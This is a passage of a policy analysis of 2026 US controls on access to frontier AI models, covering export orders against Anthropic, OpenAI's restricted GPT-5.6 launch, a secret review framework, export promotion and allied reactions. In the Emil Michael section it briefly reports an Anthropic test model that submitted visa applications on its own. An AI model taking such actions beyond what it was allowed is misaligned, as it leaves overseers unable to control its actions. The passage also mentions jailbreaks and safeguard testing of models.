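Section 3(c) is the clause that officials cite most often. It says that nothing "in this section" authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models, which means only that section 3 itself creates no such power. Officials and reporters have described the clause as a ban on licensing, but it doesn't stop an agency from using a power it already has under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves each department's legal authority. Lutnick therefore didn't violate the text of the order when he relied on the Export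 Control Reform Act of 2018 ten days later, though he arguably acted against its purpose. Whether the act gave him that authority is a separate legal question.

The order does not mention exports or foreign users, and it sets no nationality test for trusted partners, but the US government still gets the first look. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats this "exclusive US-government preview" and the June letter as signs of the same shift, in which the question of who may use a model moves from open politics into national security.

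### GPT-5.6: a request before the launch

Within weeks, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to give its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and wanted to be sure of the safeguards. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration also believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies spot threats before hostile governments got access.

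OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the models to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" and that it was cooperating because that seemed the quickest route to a general release.

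The restriction did not last long. CAISI tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on 9 July. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and said the company had made many changes during the talks.

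Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of whether the government gave OpenAI permission. One source said it had given the company the green light. A White House official said that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. That may be correct as law, but two weeks earlier, according to Axios, Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two newest models because of a Commerce Department letter, and would reasonably have taken the request as more than a suggestion.

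Judged by the argument from danger, this episode went much better than the Fable 5 one. Officials made their request before launch, so no customer lost a tool already in use, and the limited preview lasted 13 days. They also avoided the impossible task of sorting users by nationality, since American and French start-ups outside the group of 20 both had to wait. There is no public account of what the extra testing found or what OpenAI changed, so the delay may have stopped something serious or only reassured officials.

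The request also split the president's allies. Sacks had attacked Anthropic in mid-June for keeping its model on sale, but by the end of the month he was warning against limits on access to America's best models. He wrote that Trump had said the way to win the AI race was to be pro-innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

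### The clearinghouse and the list of early users

The June order also called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would share information about software flaws, check that the flaws were real and decide which to repair first. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it in voluntary collaboration with companies, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CyberScoop reported at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving information about flaws and setting priorities for repairs. If it works, it would help the overwhelmed hospital technician, who needs to know which repairs to install first more than he needs additional warnings.

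Three days later, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle had a bigger role. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies got access to frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and adds that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, now needed government approval. Quartz (2026) summarised the same report more cautiously, saying the administration was "moving to take control" of these decisions. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

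The order gives the clearinghouse no such role. Its section on Gold Eagle covers finding and repairing flaws, and elsewhere it provides for a developer and the government to choose trusted partners together. CNBC's account rests on unnamed sources, but it fits earlier events. Lutnick had attached a list of approved institutions to his letter of 26 June, and on the same day OpenAI started its preview with companies the government had cleared. By mid-July officials had at least an effective veto over early access to the strongest models.

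The argument for early access at home assumes that foreign companies get the model later. If officials choose the early users and nobody sets the length of the early period, foreign companies face serious uncertainty. A foreign bank, for example, can't tell whether it will wait three weeks or a year.

### The August framework

The voluntary framework was supposed to settle such questions. After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and went through it with companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order had classified the tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself.

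Public knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the government's 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with restricted staff access and detailed logs of who used it. Several agencies would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models rather than early versions.

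The framework excludes open models and provides that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from danger. If cyber ability makes a model a security asset, an open-weight model with that ability needs a review before release more than a closed one does, because nobody can recall it afterwards. The most likely reasons for the exclusion are practical and respectable, but they have little to do with how dangerous a model is. The administration wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and a US framework couldn't bind Chinese developers anyway.

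There is a fair case for keeping some of this secret. A published test would show attackers which abilities the NSA fears most, and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. Neither risk is a reason to hide the procedure or the rules for choosing partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would know neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any decision. The left-leaning Center for American Progress said that officials could, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election, refuse it to the Democrats, and never tell anyone. Nobody has reported anything of the kind, but the secrecy would make it hard to detect.

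Foreign governments, like everyone else outside the process, did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments.

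The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress against Fable 5's safeguards. If a foreign institute like this counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it must now wait until the US government has finished. If it doesn't, it may get no early access at all. Either way, a framework meant to catch dangerous models could delay one of the better checks on them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already argued in July that Washington's volatile approach was undermining safety efforts worldwide.

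### Emil Michael's argument

The arguments above are all based on what a model can do, but in October a senior Pentagon official argued for export controls on other grounds.

According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord with voluntary safety commitments on 29 September. Trump then created a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI), led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, became a vice chair responsible for relations with the AI companies.

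The day after the task force's first full meeting, Michael gave an interview to the technology news site The Information. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said yes when asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He cited past limits on exporting encryption and on letting foreign nationals use a technology, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. His example was Anthropic, which he said refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

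Michael's argument differs from the argument from danger, though the two are easy to confuse because both cite the same jailbreak. If the reason for a control is danger, officials should look at the model and its likely users, and lift the control when the danger passes. Michael's reason is the company's behaviour. On his view, a control could be justified for an uncooperative company even if its model is no worse than its rivals', and a cooperative company with a more dangerous model might not face one. Foreign access matters here almost entirely as a way to put pressure on the company. Losing it hurts because foreign customers cover so much of the costs, and because in June a limit on foreigners turned out to cut off Americans as well.

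His precedents give his case little support. The old limits on encryption applied to a kind of product, regardless of who made it, and were not a penalty for refusing an official's request.

A better defence of his position is that the government has no general law for licensing AI models, so its whole system depends on companies volunteering their models, reporting their accidents and keeping their promises. Companies tend to take such promises less seriously when there is no penalty for breaking them. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned every company that week that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026). An official who has to learn of a dangerous failure within hours needs some way to make companies report it.

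But an export control is a poor penalty even for that purpose. It hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. It also can't be adjusted to fit the offense, so a company that reports a jailbreak a day late could face the same order as one that conceals a theft of weights. The threat may also undermine the reporting system Michael is trying to build, which is supposed to bring early warnings of breaches and jailbreaks. A company that expects a shutdown within two hours of disclosing a jailbreak has a strong reason to argue that it has found something milder.

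Michael's remarks also make it harder to trust the stated reasons for later orders. If officials say a model is too dangerous for foreigners to use, the company's lawyers and customers will ask whether the company had first annoyed someone in Washington. An administration that believes foreign access can be dangerous would want to keep such orders separate from its disputes with companies.

### Changes since October

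The task force has so far focused on how companies manage their models. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it began a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. According to a White House account, it did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

On 3 December the White House announced dates for the commitments in the September accord. Each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to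 The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026).

Auditors could eventually give the government a better basis for its decisions than a single call from Amazon's worried chief executive. But none of the commitments with set dates covers which customers or countries may use a model. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, and until it proposes something else, Lutnick can send another letter like the one of 12 June.

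## The case for selling to foreign users

The Commerce Department, which cut foreigners off from two Claude models in June 2026, also runs a programme to promote American AI abroad. William Kimmitt, its under secretary for international trade, said in March that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). AI companies and their supporters in Washington argue that foreign sales strengthen the United States as well as enriching the developers.

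### What the country is supposed to gain

Foreign customers paid Anthropic roughly $11 billion in the first nine months of 2026. After the cost of serving them, perhaps $9 billion was left for research and computing for future models. A government that wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones has some interest in that money, but less than shareholders do, because a company may spend it on products of no use to national security and because investors might supply it if customers did not.

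Customers also tend to stay with a supplier once they have built on it. A bank in Jakarta that uses Claude to check loan documents has to write instructions for the model, connect it to the bank's files, learn what mistakes it makes and get the security department's approval. Switching to another model would mean repeating much of this work. The Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* describes the same process across whole countries, where developers build tools around a system and governments plan their purchasing around it, so a short restriction can cause a lasting loss of market share. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, writes that the United States should be exporting "lasting path dependency on the US stack". The "stack" is the chips, data centres, models and applications that together make up a working AI system.

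This effect is probably weaker for models than for the rest of the stack. Nvidia's customers have years of software written for its chips, whereas most language models take in and return text, and the big cloud providers that resell Claude also sell its rivals.

Supporters of exports also expect them to give the United States political influence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) urges the United States to become "the default supplier of AI to the world" before China can offer a credible alternative. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, argue that power goes to the most widely adopted system, which may not be the most capable one. A foreign ministry that uses American models is likely to adopt American technical formats and security tests too, and may well write its own rules to fit them. Georgetown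 Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* says the advantage comes from controlling "the channels through which AI systems are accessed and governed". With hosted access, an American company controls the channel and the US government can regulate the company.

Finally, foreign defenders repair software that Americans also use. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems when the June order arrived. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone's profits or on American market share, since a flaw can be repaired just as well if a Korean engineer finds it with a Chinese model and reports it. This is a good argument for letting foreigners use strong models, but it gives little reason to help a particular company sell them.

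### The government's own export programme

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, on promoting exports of the American AI stack, on 23 July 2025. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* says a "full-stack" package must include hardware such as chips and servers, data systems, models, security software, and services such as cloud storage. The Commerce Department launched the export programme that October, and its International Trade Administration (2025), which runs the programme, asked the public for advice on how to invite proposals. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and some confusion in the rollout. Groups of companies could apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026, and they filed 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

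On 16 November the department named the first 33 winning groups. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". The software company Salesforce, for example, is offering AI agents that run on its own cloud and use its own and other companies' models. If a buyer chooses a package, the sellers get a faster export review, a priority referral for federal financing, and help from US officials in dealing with the buyer's government. The department now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "super intelligence". From 30 November, companies can apply in a second phase for support for a single deal without offering the whole stack.

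The administration also planned to name more than two dozen "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help them win foreign business from Chinese rivals. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would announce the list. Five months earlier, in June, Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties if it served foreigners without a licence.

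The June order came during the application period. Companies were putting together packages that had to include models, and the department they were applying to had just shown it could cut off a model for every foreign customer in one evening. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, the day applications closed. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on 26 June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model of Mythos's ability approved for broad release. If the developers don't know, a foreign ministry choosing among the packages can't know either.

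Some restrictions fit the export programme much better. On the day it named the 33 groups, the department also placed new restrictions on supplying chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that someone will divert them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

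But the licence requirement for those five countries exempts chips sent to American-owned companies that meet certain reporting rules. The bank in Jakarta can therefore still use an American model on American-owned machines nearby. This policy of selling the service while keeping ownership of the hardware is coherent, but not all the deals follow it. In the same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

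The June order doesn't fit this policy, because it cut off hosted access, the kind of export over which the United States keeps the most control. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling". Just Security's essay points out that the administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China, but was now denying its allies the use of a model on a server in America. The essay also argues that the order contradicts NSPM-11, the national security memorandum Trump had signed a week earlier, which directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system American forces depend on. Any ally that read the memorandum would have good reason to want the same assurance from the United States.

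### When market share gives a state influence

A foreign sale gives the United States influence only if it changes what the buyer's government can do or wants to do. Suppose a London law firm subscribes to Claude to check its contracts. The sale needs no help from diplomats and earns Anthropic a fee, but it does not change British foreign policy.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on defence policy, sensibly proposed that the export programme should spend public money only on exports that matter to national security and that the market would not deliver on its own. It would concentrate on "swing markets", countries where private companies may invest less than the strategic interest justifies. The day before the June order, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, similarly warned against "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". Salesforce,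 for example, may not need the help, since it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

The argument for influence is much stronger when a government is choosing the systems that will run its tax office and hospitals for the next ten years. Chinese companies offer hardware, cloud services and software together at low prices, and Chinese cloud providers have committed about $84 billion to AI infrastructure through 2027, according to the Washington Examiner piece. If an American group wins such a contract, the supplier is subject to American law and the ministry's data does not go to a Chinese supplier. This choice still seems open in countries like Indonesia and Brazil. Both are also on the November list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips, so American diplomats will be offering them a package while American officials treat them as a smuggling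 risk.

There is some disagreement about how urgent this is. Leicht thinks a full Chinese export platform is still a few years away, mostly because China cannot make enough chips. That may be right about complete packages, but a foreign buyer can run a Chinese open-weight model on any suitable machine, including one with American chips. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the appeal of these models to governments that don't want to rely on American firms "whose terms of access can be changed by an American president". Beijing seems to want a say over exports as well. Stan reports that Chinese state media said in October that Beijing had cleared the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas. But a buyer who has already downloaded a model's weights can keep running it even if Washington or Beijing later changes its policy.

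Sales can also give a foreign government influence over American companies. Lawfare notes that in 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20% of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, while Nvidia had no reported prime contracts with the US government. These companies fought hard against export controls. Their large share of the Chinese market gave Washington little influence over China, but it gave the companies a reason to oppose their own government and gave Beijing sales it could threaten.

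American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* makes a broader historical objection. It argues that over 25 years the United States pursued the promises of globalisation and lost solar panels, electric vehicles, telecommunications and rare earths to China. This is a serious warning about chips, but it applies less well to hosted models, since a customer who sends prompts to a server in Virginia doesn't get a factory or a set of weights. Distillation is the exception, because every answer a developer sells to a rival laboratory is possible training material. Sales to Chinese AI companies could therefore cause, on a small scale, the kind of loss American Compass fears.

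Counting the power to cut people off as influence is also a problem, because the power weakens with use. A government that has lost a model once will probably keep a second supplier, and it will fear the next threat less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that politicising relations with the AI companies could lead foreign partners to mistrust American technology. Influence through standards and habits lasts longer, but only if buyers expect the service to continue. The national-interest argument is therefore fairly strong for contested government contracts in countries that might otherwise buy Chinese, provided Washington seldom interrupts the service. Most other sales mainly benefit the shareholders and the customer.

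### Where the companies differ

Nvidia has argued most loudly for open markets. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, called the chip controls on China a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred on Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that month that the race between the United States and China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Google complained in March 2025 that the Biden administration's export rules put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. These statements match what each company sells, but all three companies were talking about chips and data centres, so the statements are only a rough guide to their views on limiting who may use a model.

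In June 2026, OpenAI accepted a limited release of GPT-5.6 but objected to the practice becoming permanent. Its products are unavailable in China, as RTÉ reported in 2025, although some people there reach them through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

Anthropic has gone further than the others in turning customers away. Its terms already barred use from within China, but Chinese companies could get round this through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, closed that route by excluding any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and it feared its models would end up helping the Chinese military.

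TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described Anthropic's ban as the first public move by a major US AI firm to block customers by foreign ownership. This is more accurate than the claim in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) that it was the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, since OpenAI did not offer its products there either.

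TRT World put the possible cost to Anthropic in the hundreds of millions of dollars. This was a forecast, and Anthropic had some interest in making the sacrifice look large. A $300 million loss, for example, would be less than 1% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though it would have mattered more in 2025, when the company was much smaller.

The ownership rule is much easier to follow than the June order because Anthropic has to check a company's shareholders rather than the passport of every employee who logs in. A Chinese student in London with a personal account is unaffected. The rule has obvious gaps, since a firm with 49% Chinese ownership passes and a firm can hide its owners. It also would not have covered a foreign company with Chinese ties but no Chinese majority owner, which is what officials seem to have feared in the Glasswing dispute.

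### Amodei's blocking power

Anthropic also wants the government to have more power over releases. On 10 June 2026, two days before Lutnick's letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing of advanced models. He also wanted officials to be able to stop or discourage the release of any model that testing showed to be too dangerous, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

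Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules that would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and only developers that earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and AI that speeds up AI research and so worsens the other three. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the results. The government could block or deter the release of a model with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and fines would rise with the company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Anthropic also asked for safeguards against officials misusing this power.

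Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the June order on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "One reaps what one sows", according to Just Security. The criticism has some merit, since Anthropic had spent months telling officials how dangerous such models could be. But the order was quite different from Amodei's proposal, which would restrict models based on their danger, regardless of the customer's nationality. Under such a law, officials would have had to show that Fable 5 posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and judging by Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon report probably would not have been enough.

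Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted another accusation, that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds weaken this charge because they exempt small companies and put the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals. But the proposal may be both sincere and convenient for Anthropic, which can afford the evaluators. Anthropic also releases no weights, so it can change its safeguards quickly and would find it easier to satisfy a regulator than a company that publishes its weights would.

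### Why each company wants rules that bind the others

A developer that holds back alone may lose sales without making anyone safer. Suppose two developers each expect to earn $100 million a month from a new model. If both delay it for extra tests, each loses $20 million. If only one delays, some of its customers leave, so it loses $40 million and its rival gains $30 million. Suppose also that if either releases early, an attacker misuses the model, costing each company $30 million in lawsuits and lost trust.

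If both companies delay, each gets $80 million. If both release early, each gets $70 million, so both would be better off if they both delayed. But if only one releases early, it gets $100 million and the other gets $30 million. Each company earns more by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and get $70 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to delay would not solve it, because each company would still gain by breaking the promise. A law would solve it if the penalty for releasing early were more than the $20 million a company gains by releasing early while its rival delays.

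The real figures are unknown, and companies sometimes hold back anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the example helps explain why a company might ask for regulation that would cost it money. The same reasoning applies to customers. When Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned firms in 2025, no other major American developer had announced a similar ownership rule. Anthropic lost revenue, but some of those firms could presumably switch to a competitor, so the exclusion may have had little effect on their Chinese owners.

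An order aimed at one company has the same defect. For nearly three weeks in June, customers could not use Fable 5 while OpenAI and Google kept selling their models. A rule with published thresholds would at least have put all three companies in the same position. So a company can consistently ask for a government power to block releases and object to how Lutnick used the power he claimed.

However, an American law could make Anthropic and OpenAI wait the same number of months, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing weights that a company in Brazil can download. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June limits could let Chinese developers win the competition for foreign sales. If the second company in the example above is Chinese, an American law forces the first to take its $30 million, while the second can still take its $100 million. American developers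 can therefore support common rules at fairly low cost while their models are well ahead. As Chinese models catch up, American developers will lose more foreign customers with each month of delay, and their support for such rules will probably weaken.

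## What other governments want

Few countries have a company that can build a frontier model. The rest have to rely on foreign models, and in June 2026 they learned how quickly they could lose access. Many of their governments asked the US government for assured access to American models. Several also want sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that no other state can switch off. China, by contrast, has strong developers of its own, and its government mostly wants to keep control of them.

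### What allies sought at Evian

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, met in the French resort of Evian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline everywhere. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised access with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent the order to Anthropic three days earlier. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* cites diplomats who described a plan to let selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models despite the restrictions.

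If France were the partner, its government could decide which hospitals and water companies got the model, and would presumably have to answer for any misuse. If the partners were companies, the US government could choose them one by one, much as it chose the American institutions that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the French government might have no say.

The allies mostly made security arguments for access. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes a French view that denying allies the models was dangerous just when they needed stronger tools to protect energy, water, communications and health networks. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, pointed out that European and American financial systems are interconnected. Diplomatic sources in a report by The National (2026) argued that trusted partnerships would help stop China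 from catching up. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, went furthest and said the technology's potential should be "available for all countries", though he added that Europe needed to catch up.

President Emmanuel Macron of France appealed to American self-interest instead. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. This was probably the most useful argument anyone made to Lutnick, because it didn't depend on American goodwill and his department was trying to sell American AI abroad that month.

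The summit produced little in writing. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the technology's risks and opportunities, and ask a group of cyber experts to share more information. They do not mention access to models. Elsewhere the leaders, including Trump, "call on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions". They are referring mainly to energy and farm supplies, but they published the statement five days after Lutnick's letter.

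Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said nobody at the leaders' lunch had addressed the suspension "head-on". Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the EU avoided making a fuss about the order and pushed for closer cooperation. This restraint was probably sensible while Lutnick was still negotiating with Anthropic, but the allies went home without a public commitment. Macron expected progress in the coming weeks, and the G7 planned a ministers' meeting for September.

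The EU also wanted Mythos in order to study what it could do. A public body that wants to understand the danger may need a model for only a few weeks, ideally before criminals have anything similar, whereas a bank that uses one to search its own software needs it every day. Britain's AI Security Institute had this kind of short-term access to Fable 5 before the launch. The EU had to wait until about September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Anthropic began selling Fable 5 only two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so an evaluator who waits three months for a model may find that a newer one is already out.

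### Shared rules in return for shared access

The AI companies offered the leaders a way to make access more secure. At the lunch on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules for AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum on testing. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports that no binding commitments followed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that he hoped common standards would be a "pathway" to "continued access to the frontier models", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

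Altman proposed an international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. It would agree standards, provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

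The closest precedent for Altman's proposal is nuclear. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept international inspections, and in return they are supposed to get civilian nuclear technology. In practice, the countries that make reactors still decide whom to sell to. Altman's proposal has the same weakness, because he described what participants must do to get access but not what the US government would give up. Lutnick's order cut off Britain, whose experts had just helped test Fable 5. A commerce secretary could do the same to a country that followed every rule of the new forum. Altman can't promise otherwise, since OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request when his article appeared.

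The bargain would help a foreign bank more if it also bound Washington, for example to give notice before cutting off a member country or to exempt that country's cyber defenders. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair and which coordinates financial regulators. The board's standards have no legal force, and countries follow them largely because other regulators and investors are watching. That kind of pressure might well stop a company from skipping a safety test, but it seems much less likely to stop a president who thinks there is an emergency from cutting off foreign access.

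Brookings, a Washington think tank, called the companies' proposal "obviously self-serving" but urged the G7 to accept it, provided the rules are enforceable. Enforcing them would be hard, even against the companies. An inspector can visit an aircraft factory or a uranium plant and see what it makes, but an outsider has little chance of telling whether a developer training a model in a data centre has kept to the rules.

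Mensch had a different objection, warning that "owning the standards and enforcing them" is a way for American companies to make themselves impossible to challenge abroad. He has a commercial interest in saying this, as he runs one of the few European competitors, but he has a point. A test that takes fifty people several months would be a much greater burden for Mistral than for OpenAI. American companies would probably also write much of the test, because they have the most experience with the models it covers.

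It is also unclear whether China would take part. In May, OpenAI supported a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). By July, one of Altman's ideas was to start with the G7, which does not include China, according to Kahn's *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (2026). Leaving China out makes agreement easier, and at Evian the leaders were most united on Chinese competition. But then the rules would not bind the developers of the strongest open-weight models.

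### The cryptography findings of December

A government without frontier models may also depend on others to tell it what those models have found. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

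Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and that it affected algorithms in current use. But he said questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so other allies may well have heard less. European officials and researchers fear having to rely on US intelligence agencies to judge the security of their own networks (Clark and Roussi 2026, *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus*).

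There is a good case for the secrecy. A weakness in the underlying mathematics can take years to remove, because every bank, browser and government office that uses the algorithm has to replace it, and a published method would help attackers until they do. A German bank also doesn't need to know exactly what is wrong with its encryption to start replacing it. The US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers, are public, and the companies say they use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

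But the bank can't tell how urgent the work is. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the British agency has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Both may be reasonable, since Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat, but anyone who doesn't know which algorithms are weak has to guess which timetable to follow. The NSA is also considering curbs on AI research into cryptography, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Encryption warning* (2026). Depending on how officials write them, these curbs could stop European researchers from using American models to look for the same weaknesses.

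### Was the June order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe?

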